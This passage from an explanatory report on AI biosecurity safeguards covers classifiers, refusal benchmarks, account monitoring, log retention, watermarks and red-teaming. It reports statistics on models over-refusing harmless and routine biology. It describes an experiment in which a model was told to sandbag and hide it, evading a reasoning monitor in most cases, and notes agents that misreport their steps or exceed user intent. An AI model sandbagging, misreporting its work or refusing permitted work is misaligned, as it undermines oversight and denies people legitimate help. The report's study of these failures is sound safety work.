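Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

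The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and a naive training method would train the probe to flag those too. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not set off an alarm.

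| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier for everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A month-long trial ran the last design on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded what it would have refused. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. So the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

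Cunningham and colleagues contrast this 0.05% with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers*, but most of that improvement did not come from the new architecture. They also report that a system of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The saving in compute is much larger and is the better argument for using two stages.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% could be a serious burden for biologists, because it is a share of all traffic. If one request in a hundred were about biology and all the refusals fell on those requests, the system would refuse 5% of them. There is some reason to expect refusals to fall unevenly, because when Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe by itself, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

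OpenAI's first stage checks whether the conversation is about biology, which is simpler than checking for attempts at misuse, as Anthropic's first stage does. A topic filter keeps most conversations on a general chatbot out of the second stage, because few people there discuss biology, but on a service for biologists it would send nearly everything through.

### Rare harm and many alarms

Three measures describe how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Precision depends on how common harmful requests are as well as on the classifier, so a classifier that does well in a test can still produce mostly false alarms in use if harmful requests are rare.

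In an invented example, a provider receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 95%, so on average it catches 9.5 of the harmful requests. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. The filter's precision, the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful, is therefore about 0.1%. For half the flagged requests to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

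Whether the provider should block all 10,000 requests depends on how much a block disrupts the user and how much harm the 10 dangerous requests could do. Interrupting 1% of users may be worthwhile if one of those 10 could contribute to a pandemic. Blocking is easier to justify with a fallback, because users still get an answer from another model and lose only the difference in quality. The Frontier Model Forum also lists an experimental option in which the system secretly slows its answers or gives wrong ones to flagged users. At this precision, it would mislead about a thousand honest users for every dangerous one, and some of those honest users might use the false information in a laboratory.

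Human review of every alarm is harder to defend. At five minutes each, 10,000 alarms would take one person more than 830 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A reviewer who finds one real case per thousand alarms may also start to dismiss them without much thought.

A second classifier can make review manageable. Suppose it keeps 95% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. The reviewers then receive about 109 cases, nine of them real, and can spend an hour on each. It is optimistic to assume, as this does, that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, because the same alarming vocabulary could mislead both. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers were more alike than those of the probe and a separate classifier. This helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

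Unlike a real provider, the provider in the example also knows that there are 10 harmful requests. In real traffic, developers don't know how many harmful requests the filter missed, so they have to estimate recall from test prompts. A person whose request is blocked can also rephrase it and try again, so a recall of 95% per request does not mean that the filter stops 95% of the people who intend harm.

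### Measuring the balance with BioTIER

A filter that refused everything would have perfect recall, so a useful test must also include harmless requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds among its 542 prompts, written by 15 specialists at or working with SecureBio. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, which the benchmark's policy would deny to all ordinary users. Another 149 concern dual-use research that models should discuss only with verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many come close to dangerous subjects.

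Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt 10 times on each of 52 models. A response counted as a refusal if the provider's filter stopped it or if the model gave no substantive answer. Three smaller language models classified the unclear cases by majority vote, and all three gave the same verdict on about 96% of them. Substantive answers counted even if they were wrong or incomplete, so the scores measure how often a system answers and don't distinguish dangerous advice from useless advice.

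SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal rates on 398 restricted prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistaken refusals clustered in subjects close to the restricted ones. SecureBio interprets such errors as poor judgement of borderline risks and expects clearer definitions to reduce them.

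The four most cautious of the 52 models scored well overall but shared a weakness on one subject, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. That subject accounted for 42–45% of the restricted prompts these four models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. A developer who looked only at the overall score would not know which rules to rewrite.

Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models again on 2 July 2026, with the same prompts and grading.

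| Model | Restricted prompts refused, May | Restricted prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

As Gemini improved, its refusals shifted from the model itself to an outside filter, which produced none of them in May and almost all of them in July. The share of harmless prompts that each of the four models answered changed by about two percentage points at most. Google evidently made Gemini more cautious about dangerous biology with little effect on its answers to harmless prompts. The other changes show that a published score can quickly go out of date.

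More recent results are mixed. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. In November, Reflection ran the benchmark on 13 open-weight models. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the restricted prompts, Beam 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. The other ten each refused 35.9% or less. All 13 answered at least 97.2% of the harmless prompts.

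These figures should not be combined into one ranking. Marshall and colleagues had measured GPT-OSS-120B at 47.1%, 14 points lower than Reflection did. The two teams used different models as judges, and GPT-OSS-120B was one of Reflection's three judges. Nobody has shown that the choice of judges caused the difference, but a gap that large between two tests of the same model makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

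BioTIER's harmless prompts also tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its restricted ones, so they may be easier to recognise as safe. Results are worse on longer research tasks. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, describes a test of AI agents on routine tasks from published research and on fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. GPT-5.5 answers about 98% or more of BioTIER's harmless prompts, but in this test its provider's filters refused 40% of the routine tasks.

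Part of this difference comes from how LatchBio and BioTIER classify refusals. The routine tasks include work with dangerous viruses and toxins, some of which BioTIER would reserve for verified scientists. A refusal that LatchBio counts as an obstacle to research may be the correct response to an anonymous user under BioTIER.

*RefusalBench*, another test using biology prompts, scores models by Youden's J, the share of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal of harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 was among the more permissive models in BioTIER, so results evidently depend heavily on the choice of prompts or on how a provider serves the model. J also gives equal weight to a percentage point of either refusal rate, although in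 the invented example above, one point of false positives meant 10,000 interrupted users and one point of recall meant a tenth of a harmful request.

### What a single request leaves out

Some errors occur because classifiers react to words more than to biology. LatchBio found that refusals followed the surface language of a request, so a routine task with alarming terms could be refused while a real hazard in the data went unnoticed. LatchBio later tested stand-alone safety classifiers in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, where it noted that the systems of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all tended to refuse routine requests more often than hazardous ones. A classifier that understands biology better should make fewer of these errors.

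Even a perfect understanding of the biology would not reveal a user's purpose, since the same work on a toxin can lead to a medicine or a poison. For BioTIER's 149 dual-use prompts, the right response depends on who is asking. A classifier that is given only the text has to treat everyone who sends the same prompt the same way, so it will be wrong for some of them.

Developers handle this uncertainty differently. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused both conceptual and practical questions more often than other companies' models did. Focusing refusals on practical instructions leaves students freer to learn, but the classifier must then recognise when an explanation is detailed enough to use.

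Earlier turns of the conversation can provide some of the missing context. A question about how long a virus survives in the air is more concerning after a refused request for help with an attack than after a discussion of hospital ventilation. BioTIER cannot test the use of earlier turns because each of its prompts stands alone.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BioShield*, propose a filter that takes the conversation into account. Before the model sees a request, one language model rates its harmfulness from 1 to 5 and another judges whether the user's intent seems unsafe. The filter combines these with the ratings of recent requests:

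R = αS + βH + λI

*S* is the rating of the current request, *H* is the sum of the recent ratings, and *I* is the judgement of intent, which is 1 if unsafe and 0 if not. The weights α, β and λ determine how much each counts. If *R* is below a threshold, the request goes to the model. Otherwise, the filter rewrites the request to remove operational details and scores it again. If the score is still too high after a set number of attempts, the filter refuses the request.

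After the model answers, a second step rates the answer for harm and checks whether it fits the user's question and the safety policy. An answer that fails goes through a similar cycle of rewriting, with refusal as the last resort. A user might therefore get a safe general answer where a simpler filter would have given none, but it could answer a slightly different question.

Adding up past ratings can penalise legitimate work. In Das and colleagues' test data, questions about growing a pathogen are rated 3. With invented weights of α = 1, β = 0.25 and λ = 2, and a threshold of 5, the vaccine researcher's first question scores 3 and passes. By the fourth such question, the three earlier ratings add 0.25 × 9, which brings the total to 5.25. The filter intervenes, although the researcher has shown no sign of bad intent and no question was rated higher than the first. A real system would need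 weights that distinguish a conversation moving towards harm from one that stays on a sensitive subject.

BioShield is still a prototype. In an early test with the request filter on, 22.7% of attacks spread over several turns succeeded. Das and colleagues call this a reduction but do not give the rate without the filter, so the filter's effect is unknown. They also do not report how many harmless conversations it interrupted.

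Commercial systems are also making more use of context. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it released after GPT-5.6, handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones, including in severe cases where the danger lies in the surrounding context. That comparison covers many kinds of harm, with no separate result for biology. A filter that reads only the current conversation loses its context when the user opens a new one, so finding patterns across sessions requires account-level monitoring.

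## Records of use, account monitoring and investigation

Account-level monitoring covers what a user does over days or weeks, so it can reveal a pattern that no single conversation contains. It can also uncover misuse after the model has answered. The provider can't take the answer back, but it can close the account, look for related accounts and alert other companies or the authorities. How much of this it can do depends on what it has recorded.

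### What a useful record contains

If a host learns that one of its models may have helped with dangerous work, it will want to know which account sent the requests, who controls that account, and what the model returned. A thorough log would include the time, account, model version, request, answer, any classifier scores, and each call the model made to an outside tool. For a design model, the request and the answer may be sequences instead of text.

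The link between an account and a person is often the weakest part of the record. Anyone can open a consumer account with a new email address. Vetting ties an account to a person or organisation, but someone else may obtain the credentials. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes extortionists who stole a company's API key (the code that lets its software use a model) and used it in attacks on other organisations for about three weeks. A log of those requests would have led investigators first to the victim of the theft. Providers therefore have reason to watch for sudden changes in the location or pattern of an account's requests, even when they have verified its owner.

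Complete logs also contain much of the users' research. An organization that hosts design models could instead store only a cryptographic hash of each generated sequence. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long sequence. If investigators later found a suspicious sequence, the organization could compute its hash and look for a match. But changing one letter of a sequence changes its hash, so this method finds only exact copies. The hash also doesn't show what the user was trying to do.

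### Agents and human approval

A transcript is an incomplete record of an agent's work. An agent may query a database, run a design model and send a program to a robot, and its written summary may leave out a step or describe it wrongly. The log should therefore include the command each tool received and the result it returned.

Some agents already control laboratory equipment. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, in which language-model agents write protocols and translate them into instructions for a two-armed robot. BioMARS grew cells and moved them to fresh containers about as well as people did by hand. In another set of experiments, programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequences. The transcript from such a system may show only what the agent planned, and the equipment's log is better evidence of what happened.

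Logs help after the fact, but to prevent a harmful step, the laboratory needs a person to approve it first. Approval makes most sense before actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as ordering DNA, starting work with a live pathogen or changing a safety setting. If the system asked for approval before every transfer of liquid, people would soon click "yes" without reading. That person also needs to see and understand the actual command, because an agent's description of its plan may contain the error that the check is supposed to catch.

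In *LabApprentice*, people worked at the bench, which gave them a chance to object. People have fewer such chances as robots take over the manual work. Common rules for these robots are at an early stage. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions one attempt, the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents to operate physical devices safely. The company has opened it as a research preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers.

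### Who may read the logs

Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, the Mythos class (which includes the Fable models), are among the more detailed that a provider has published. By default, no Anthropic employee can read a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it for potential harm. Software records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot change or suppress, and eligible customers can get their own audit logs. The company automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

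The June version of these rules was somewhat stricter. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed employees to see a conversation only if a flag indicated potential *serious* harm or the customer had asked in writing. It said the reviewers' software prevented copying, exporting and downloading, and it allowed longer storage only for a safety investigation or a legal requirement. Under the current wording, an automated flag is enough for longer storage. The change matters more to a virology laboratory than to most customers, because safety classifiers flag harmless biology fairly often. The new wording does not show that reviewers behave differently, but a customer with secret research has to plan for what the rules permit.

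### From an alert to a decision

OpenAI said in 2025 that if its automated and human reviews find biological misuse, it can suspend the account and investigate the user further, and in egregious cases may notify law enforcement. This policy statement gives no figures for how often the company has taken any of these steps. Anthropic's September report is more informative because it describes actual investigations.

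One case involved an account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic found that it belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. An automated system can detect that volume even when every message looks harmless. However, a drug company with an automated research pipeline could easily send as many requests, so providers should investigate a high-volume account before banning it.

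Counting safety flags can mislead in a similar way. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, an honest virologist who sends 2,000 of them will get about 20 flags. A new user with three flags in five requests may deserve more attention. A sensible monitor would compare each user's requests with those of others doing similar work and, for vetted users, with the project they described when they applied.

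A human specialist can also consider information that has little to do with biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. According to the application, researchers would do the work at a military institute. This and the application's content led the company to investigate further, and it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it.

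The provider must then decide what to do about the account, often without knowing the user's intent. A warning or a request for an explanation is reasonable when a verified scientist's work has drifted beyond the approved project. It is a poor response to someone who is deliberately hiding their activity, because it gives them time to move elsewhere. Suspending the account stops the use while reviewers investigate, and the provider can reverse the suspension if they find an innocent explanation. Permanently banning users or referring them to the authorities does more damage to someone wrongly accused, so these steps need stronger evidence.

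### The September 2026 disclosure

Anthropic published its five biological cases on 10 September 2026. It believed it was the first private company to disclose evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. The table lists what Anthropic saw in each case and leaves out the science.

| Case | Notable features of the use | Did the safety classifier block the work? |
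|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application connected with a military institute, sent through an unauthorised access platform | Yes, all the requests that led to the investigation |
| 2 | Thousands of messages over several weeks from a region Anthropic does not serve | No; all of it ran on Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such high-risk work |
| 3 | A grant application drafted in about an hour through a reseller linked to banned accounts | No |
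| 4 | Work for a state-supported programme, from a region Anthropic does not serve | Largely not |
| 5 | Progress reports for a national programme, with important details deliberately left vague | Largely not |

Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases and used what it learned to revise its safeguards. In the first case, it also worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and notified government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

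Many news reports said that Anthropic had "blocked" the scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, published the same day, used the word in its opening sentence, along with Anthropic's more careful phrase about use that "could support biological weapons development". "Blocked" is accurate for the accounts, but it can make the filters seem more effective than they were. In the last three cases, Claude did much of what the users asked before the company closed their accounts.

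In the fourth and fifth cases, Anthropic banned the users for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. Had they done the same work in a country that Anthropic serves, the company would have had to decide whether to ban them based on the biology alone, and it says that nobody can reliably determine intent in such technical dual-use work. The two bans are therefore weak evidence that account monitoring can separate dangerous research from legitimate research.

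The bans in the first case did not last either. Within weeks of returning, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users continued to reach Claude, which gave editorial help with research papers from the same project. A ban is a minor setback for someone who can open another account in minutes. It is harder to get around in a trusted access programme, because a banned user would have to pass the identity and affiliation checks again.

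Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Even in this targeted search, most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries, biological agents and research techniques. It had good reason to, since the people involved are working scientists and identifying them could put them in danger. But without those details, an independent virologist can't judge whether the work was unusual for its field, and outsiders can't ask the researchers for their side.

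Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, in *The New York Times*, quotes two outside experts who read the report before its release. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the cases supported existing concerns about covert use. Their experience gives their opinions some weight, though less than if they had examined the company's logs.

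Weber's description also goes beyond what the company had established. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research in the first case into a weapon. The article itself opens by calling the cases "several potential plots". Anthropic's evidence supports the more limited conclusion that state-linked scientists doing research with possible military uses wanted to use Claude enough to hide their identities and locations.

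Outsiders also can't tell how typical the five cases are, because Anthropic chose them as illustrations and gives no total for biological investigations. Anthropic itself cannot know how many similar users it missed. It concludes in the report that safe access to advanced biological models requires data retention and information about users' institutions. Customers had been objecting to Anthropic's retention policy all summer, so the company had an interest in that conclusion. It may still be right, but an independent review of the underlying records would make it more convincing.

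### Sharing findings between companies

A ban by one company may only move the work to another. In Anthropic's first case, the platform could switch to a competitor's model when Claude refused a request. The competitor would have seen some of the traffic without knowing about the refusals or the military connection. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected companies, which gave them a chance to look for the same users. It did the same in several cases of conventional weapons development. Its report does not say what the other companies did with the information.

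Companies can share such information without handing over whole conversations. Network addresses, payment details and the names of front companies may be enough for another provider to find related accounts. In the same September report, Anthropic published web domains and a network address linked to a fraudulent dating-app business, and any company could search its own logs for them. It published nothing comparable for the biological cases, where such details could have helped people identify the scientists.

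Sharing warnings can also harm innocent users. If several providers act on one company's mistaken suspicion, a scientist could lose access to most of the leading models at once, possibly without learning why. A provider that receives a warning should treat it as a reason to review its own evidence. It should also find out what the first company suspected and how confident it was, since a link to a banned reseller calls for a very different response than a request for help with a weapon.

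### Confidential research and the 30-day rule

Many organisations want the provider to keep none of their data. Under zero data retention, the provider checks each request and answer as it handles them, then discards both, but it may keep some results of the checks. Anthropic, for example, says in its guidance on such agreements that it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A reviewer could therefore see that an account had 40 flags, but could not read the requests that triggered them.

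On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days for its Mythos-class models, even for organisations that had zero-retention agreements for other models. Anthropic says some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt in the hope that one will get through. The company's biological cases give this argument some support. In the first case, users reached Claude through partners with zero data retention, both before and after the bans.

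Thirty days of records is enough to catch a burst of attempts or a reseller with unusual traffic, but research projects last for months or years. An investigator who starts late will see only the most recent part of a project unless earlier requests triggered a flag.

The objections were practical as well as matters of principle. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies found it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A business that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers and revise their contracts. A drug developer would also have a month of its unpublished work stored on another company's computers.

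Such companies have another reason for concern. In its September report, Anthropic notes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to Claude, and it counts this as valuable information for defence. A company could disclose legitimate secrets in the same way.

Anthropic still applies the 30-day retention requirement to Mythos 5.2 by default, although the title of Willing's article suggests the requirement is gone. A temporary exception lets eligible cybersecurity customers keep their existing zero-retention arrangements. Vetted life scientists have no equivalent exception, so they must accept the 30-day retention or qualify for a newer system that Anthropic built in response to the objections.

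### Monitoring data in the customer's own storage

Anthropic announced that system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026. It had developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks and healthcare companies. According to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the company opened a public beta to eligible organisations on 23 November.

The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. When they find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The Safety Case contains no prompts or answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The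 team looks up the flagged transcripts in its own storage, investigates, and reports back to Anthropic.

The system can also flag an agent that goes beyond its user's intentions, for example by breaking into a database. This is useful in a laboratory where an agent runs for hours without a person reading each step.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* suggests that customers should ask where a provider stores their data, how long it keeps them, and what it does with them. The answers differ considerably between the three arrangements.

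| | Zero data retention | 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores prompts and answers | Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partner | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer |
| Can automated systems compare requests over time? | Only through saved classifier results | Yes | Yes |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Nobody at Anthropic | Approved reviewers | The customer's own staff |

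For an honest, well-run company, the new arrangement may produce better decisions than Anthropic's own review. Someone inside a vaccine company can check whether an alarming request belongs to an approved project, and can ask the scientist who sent it. Staff who already have permission to see confidential data read such requests.

The customer must also pay for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now find staff to handle the alerts too. As with OpenAI's rules on insiders, this is harder for a small organisation, which may have no one who is both independent of the project and able to judge its virology.

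A more serious weakness is that the customer itself may be responsible for the misuse. If a laboratory's management supports the dangerous work, or a business secretly resells access, the alert goes to people who already know about it. Anthropic depends on the customer to investigate honestly and report what it finds, so much of the protection that log review would otherwise provide has to come from Anthropic's choice of eligible organisations. A group that divides its work between several customers may also be harder to notice when each customer's records are stored separately.

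Anthropic announced the system without figures for how much misuse it detects or how many false alerts it raises. The system is free, and Anthropic says it does not change how the models behave, so classifiers that check individual requests should work as before.

In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a similar idea, called Private Safety Processing, with a few early customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) says the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the prompts or answers. The data can stay on the customer's systems, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys that the customer controls. Sending a signal to OpenAI would make it harder for a dishonest customer to conceal an alert. OpenAI planned a wider release and a technical paper for September.

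### Watermarks on generated sequences

Logs are less useful once a user has downloaded a design and passed it on. A watermark is a pattern in the sequence itself that lets someone with the right key recognise which model produced it. Most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, have more than one three-letter DNA code, so a model can often choose between codes to form such a pattern without changing the protein.

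One approach resembles a method for marking text from language models. A secret key labels about half of the acceptable choices at each position as favoured, and the generator picks favoured choices more often than chance would. A detector with the same key then counts them. If *k* of the *n* choices in a sequence are favoured, the strength of the evidence is roughly:

z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model picks the favoured choice 60% of the time. A sequence with 100 choices would typically have 60 favoured ones, which gives a *z* of 2. About 3% of unmarked sequences would score at least that high by chance, far too many for a DNA maker to treat a match as proof. With 1,000 choices and 600 favoured ones, *z* is about 6.3, and fewer than one unmarked sequence in a billion would match. Long sequences can therefore carry a much more reliable mark than short ones,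 although a user may need only a short sequence.

Biology also limits how developers can mark sequences. Changing an amino acid at an important position can stop a protein from working, and even a DNA change that leaves the protein the same can affect how much of it a cell makes. Heavy marking may therefore make designs worse, but a faint mark may be lost when a scientist edits the sequence for ordinary reasons. Developers would have to test marked designs in the laboratory to find an acceptable balance.

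A detected watermark shows where a design probably came from, but not whether it is dangerous. It can show who requested the design only if the host uses a different key for each account. DNA makers would need a way to check for marks from many models, but giving every maker the keys would make the marks easier to forge or remove. Because people who download open weights can generate sequences without a mark, DNA makers would still have to screen unmarked orders as carefully as before.

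## Testing the safeguards by attacking them

Red-teamers attack the safeguards to find misuse that filters and account monitoring would miss. Companies usually publish the results alongside tests of how much biology their models know, and readers can easily confuse the two.

### What the model can do, and how hard it is to get

A safeguard test measures how much effort someone needs to get dangerous help from the system a company actually offers, while a capability test measures how much of that help the model could give without safeguards. A model that can give little help with virology can pose little danger even if its safeguards are weak, but a single gap in the safeguards of a very capable model may matter a great deal.

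Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is when it is tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company corrected for this in tests of laboratory troubleshooting by counting every refusal as a correct answer. On 60 questions about tacit knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63.3% to 90.0%, above the experts' 80%. For some harder tests of biological design, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which lacks the usual refusals.

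Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four troubleshooting tests but on none of the four current design tests. One design test asks for predictions of how mutations change a human protein and has a threshold of 0.60. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, so refusals evidently don't explain Astra's failure to reach the threshold on that test.

A low score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Better prompts, better tools or longer runs might bring out more. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power. A model could also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. OpenAI concedes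 that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that held back, though this result doesn't show that Astra did so in the biology tests.

Neither capability tests nor attacks on the safeguards measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on this. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured something close to it, but needed 153 people and eight weeks. Companies can hardly repeat that for every release, so they combine the two kinds of test and estimate the uplift.

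### Measuring the strength of a safeguard

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that a system refuses. On the BioTIER prompts, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the restricted requests, about 17 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, about four points less than Sol.

A fixed set of prompts doesn't allow for repeated attempts, which matter even when each one is unlikely to work. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

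P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. OpenAI therefore also tests Astra against automated attackers that get *n* attempts, and counts the defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of them.

One harmful answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many different steps, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many restricted requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI first measures how much restricted content an attack unlocks. A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, so OpenAI then measures how much the model's performance drops under the attack.

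Suppose an attack gets a model to answer 80% of a set of restricted questions, but cuts the accuracy of those answers from 60% to 20%. The attacker gets correct answers to only 16% of the questions, compared with 60% from an unprotected model. A novice also couldn't tell which answers were correct. Testers who counted only refusals would rate this attack a serious breach.

AISI measures the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes of expert time on the first system, but more than seven hours and a new method on the second. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the newer safeguards had made an attack harder to develop but had not prevented it.

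The seven hours were an expert's time, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer. On a live service, failed attempts might also get the attacker's account suspended before one succeeds. The comparison measures how often the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

Protection varied widely between companies and subjects. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and some restricted requests succeeded without one. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and scores on a general science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort a company had put into its defences.

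To connect attack times with real risk, a developer needs to know how many people the extra effort would deter. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) presents a method for this, developed with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. Red-teamers attack each safeguard separately, the developer combines the results into an estimate of the total delay, and an "uplift model" converts that delay into an estimate of how much misuse the safeguards prevent.

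As an invented example, suppose 100 people try to misuse a model, and half of those remaining give up after every 20 hours of failure. If a safeguard takes seven hours to defeat, about 78 of them will keep trying long enough to defeat it. If it takes 70 hours, about nine will. These estimates depend heavily on how soon people give up, and nobody has good data on that. The method is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard than for predicting attacks.

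### Who carries out the attacks

The table shows how OpenAI and AISI have organised the main forms of red-teaming.

| Who attacks | Access | What counts as a failure | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | The model's reasoning and the internal safety policies | An attack that works across many tasks | The company |
| Automated attackers | Often the same as staff | Help that could make a harmful request succeed | The company, which trains the model on some attacks |
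| Biologists paired with security specialists | The complete system | Harmful help that gets past all the defences | The company |
| Private red-teaming firms | A test version that shows which layer blocked a request | An attack that opens restricted subjects without badly weakening the model | The company, with a record of the attack |
| Government institutes | Agreed with each company | A universal jailbreak that gives accurate restricted answers | The company in detail, the public in general terms |
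| Bounty hunters | An ordinary account and a bounty platform | One prompt that gets every question in a set answered | The company, under a confidentiality agreement |

Much of the difference between these tests comes from how much access the testers have. Staff who can read the model's reasoning and the policies can see why an attack failed and revise it, so they should find faults faster than outsiders. But they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguards. Bounty hunters have less information but bring a wider range of ideas.

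Automated attackers can try far more variations than people can. One measured part of the automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 hours of processor time, counting only the work of the model under attack. OpenAI found no serious return of old weaknesses, but it found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with cyberattacks, and then fixed them. It gives no separate count for biology.

A model may learn to resist the attackers used in its training but remain weak against others. OpenAI therefore used an attacker whose work it had kept out of training to write half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests. Astra did well on these tests too, which is better evidence of general resistance than success against familiar attacks.

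Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards, using people and automated methods. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI does not say how many testers or hours were involved, or how much of the work concerned biology, so outsiders can't tell how much biological testing it reflects.

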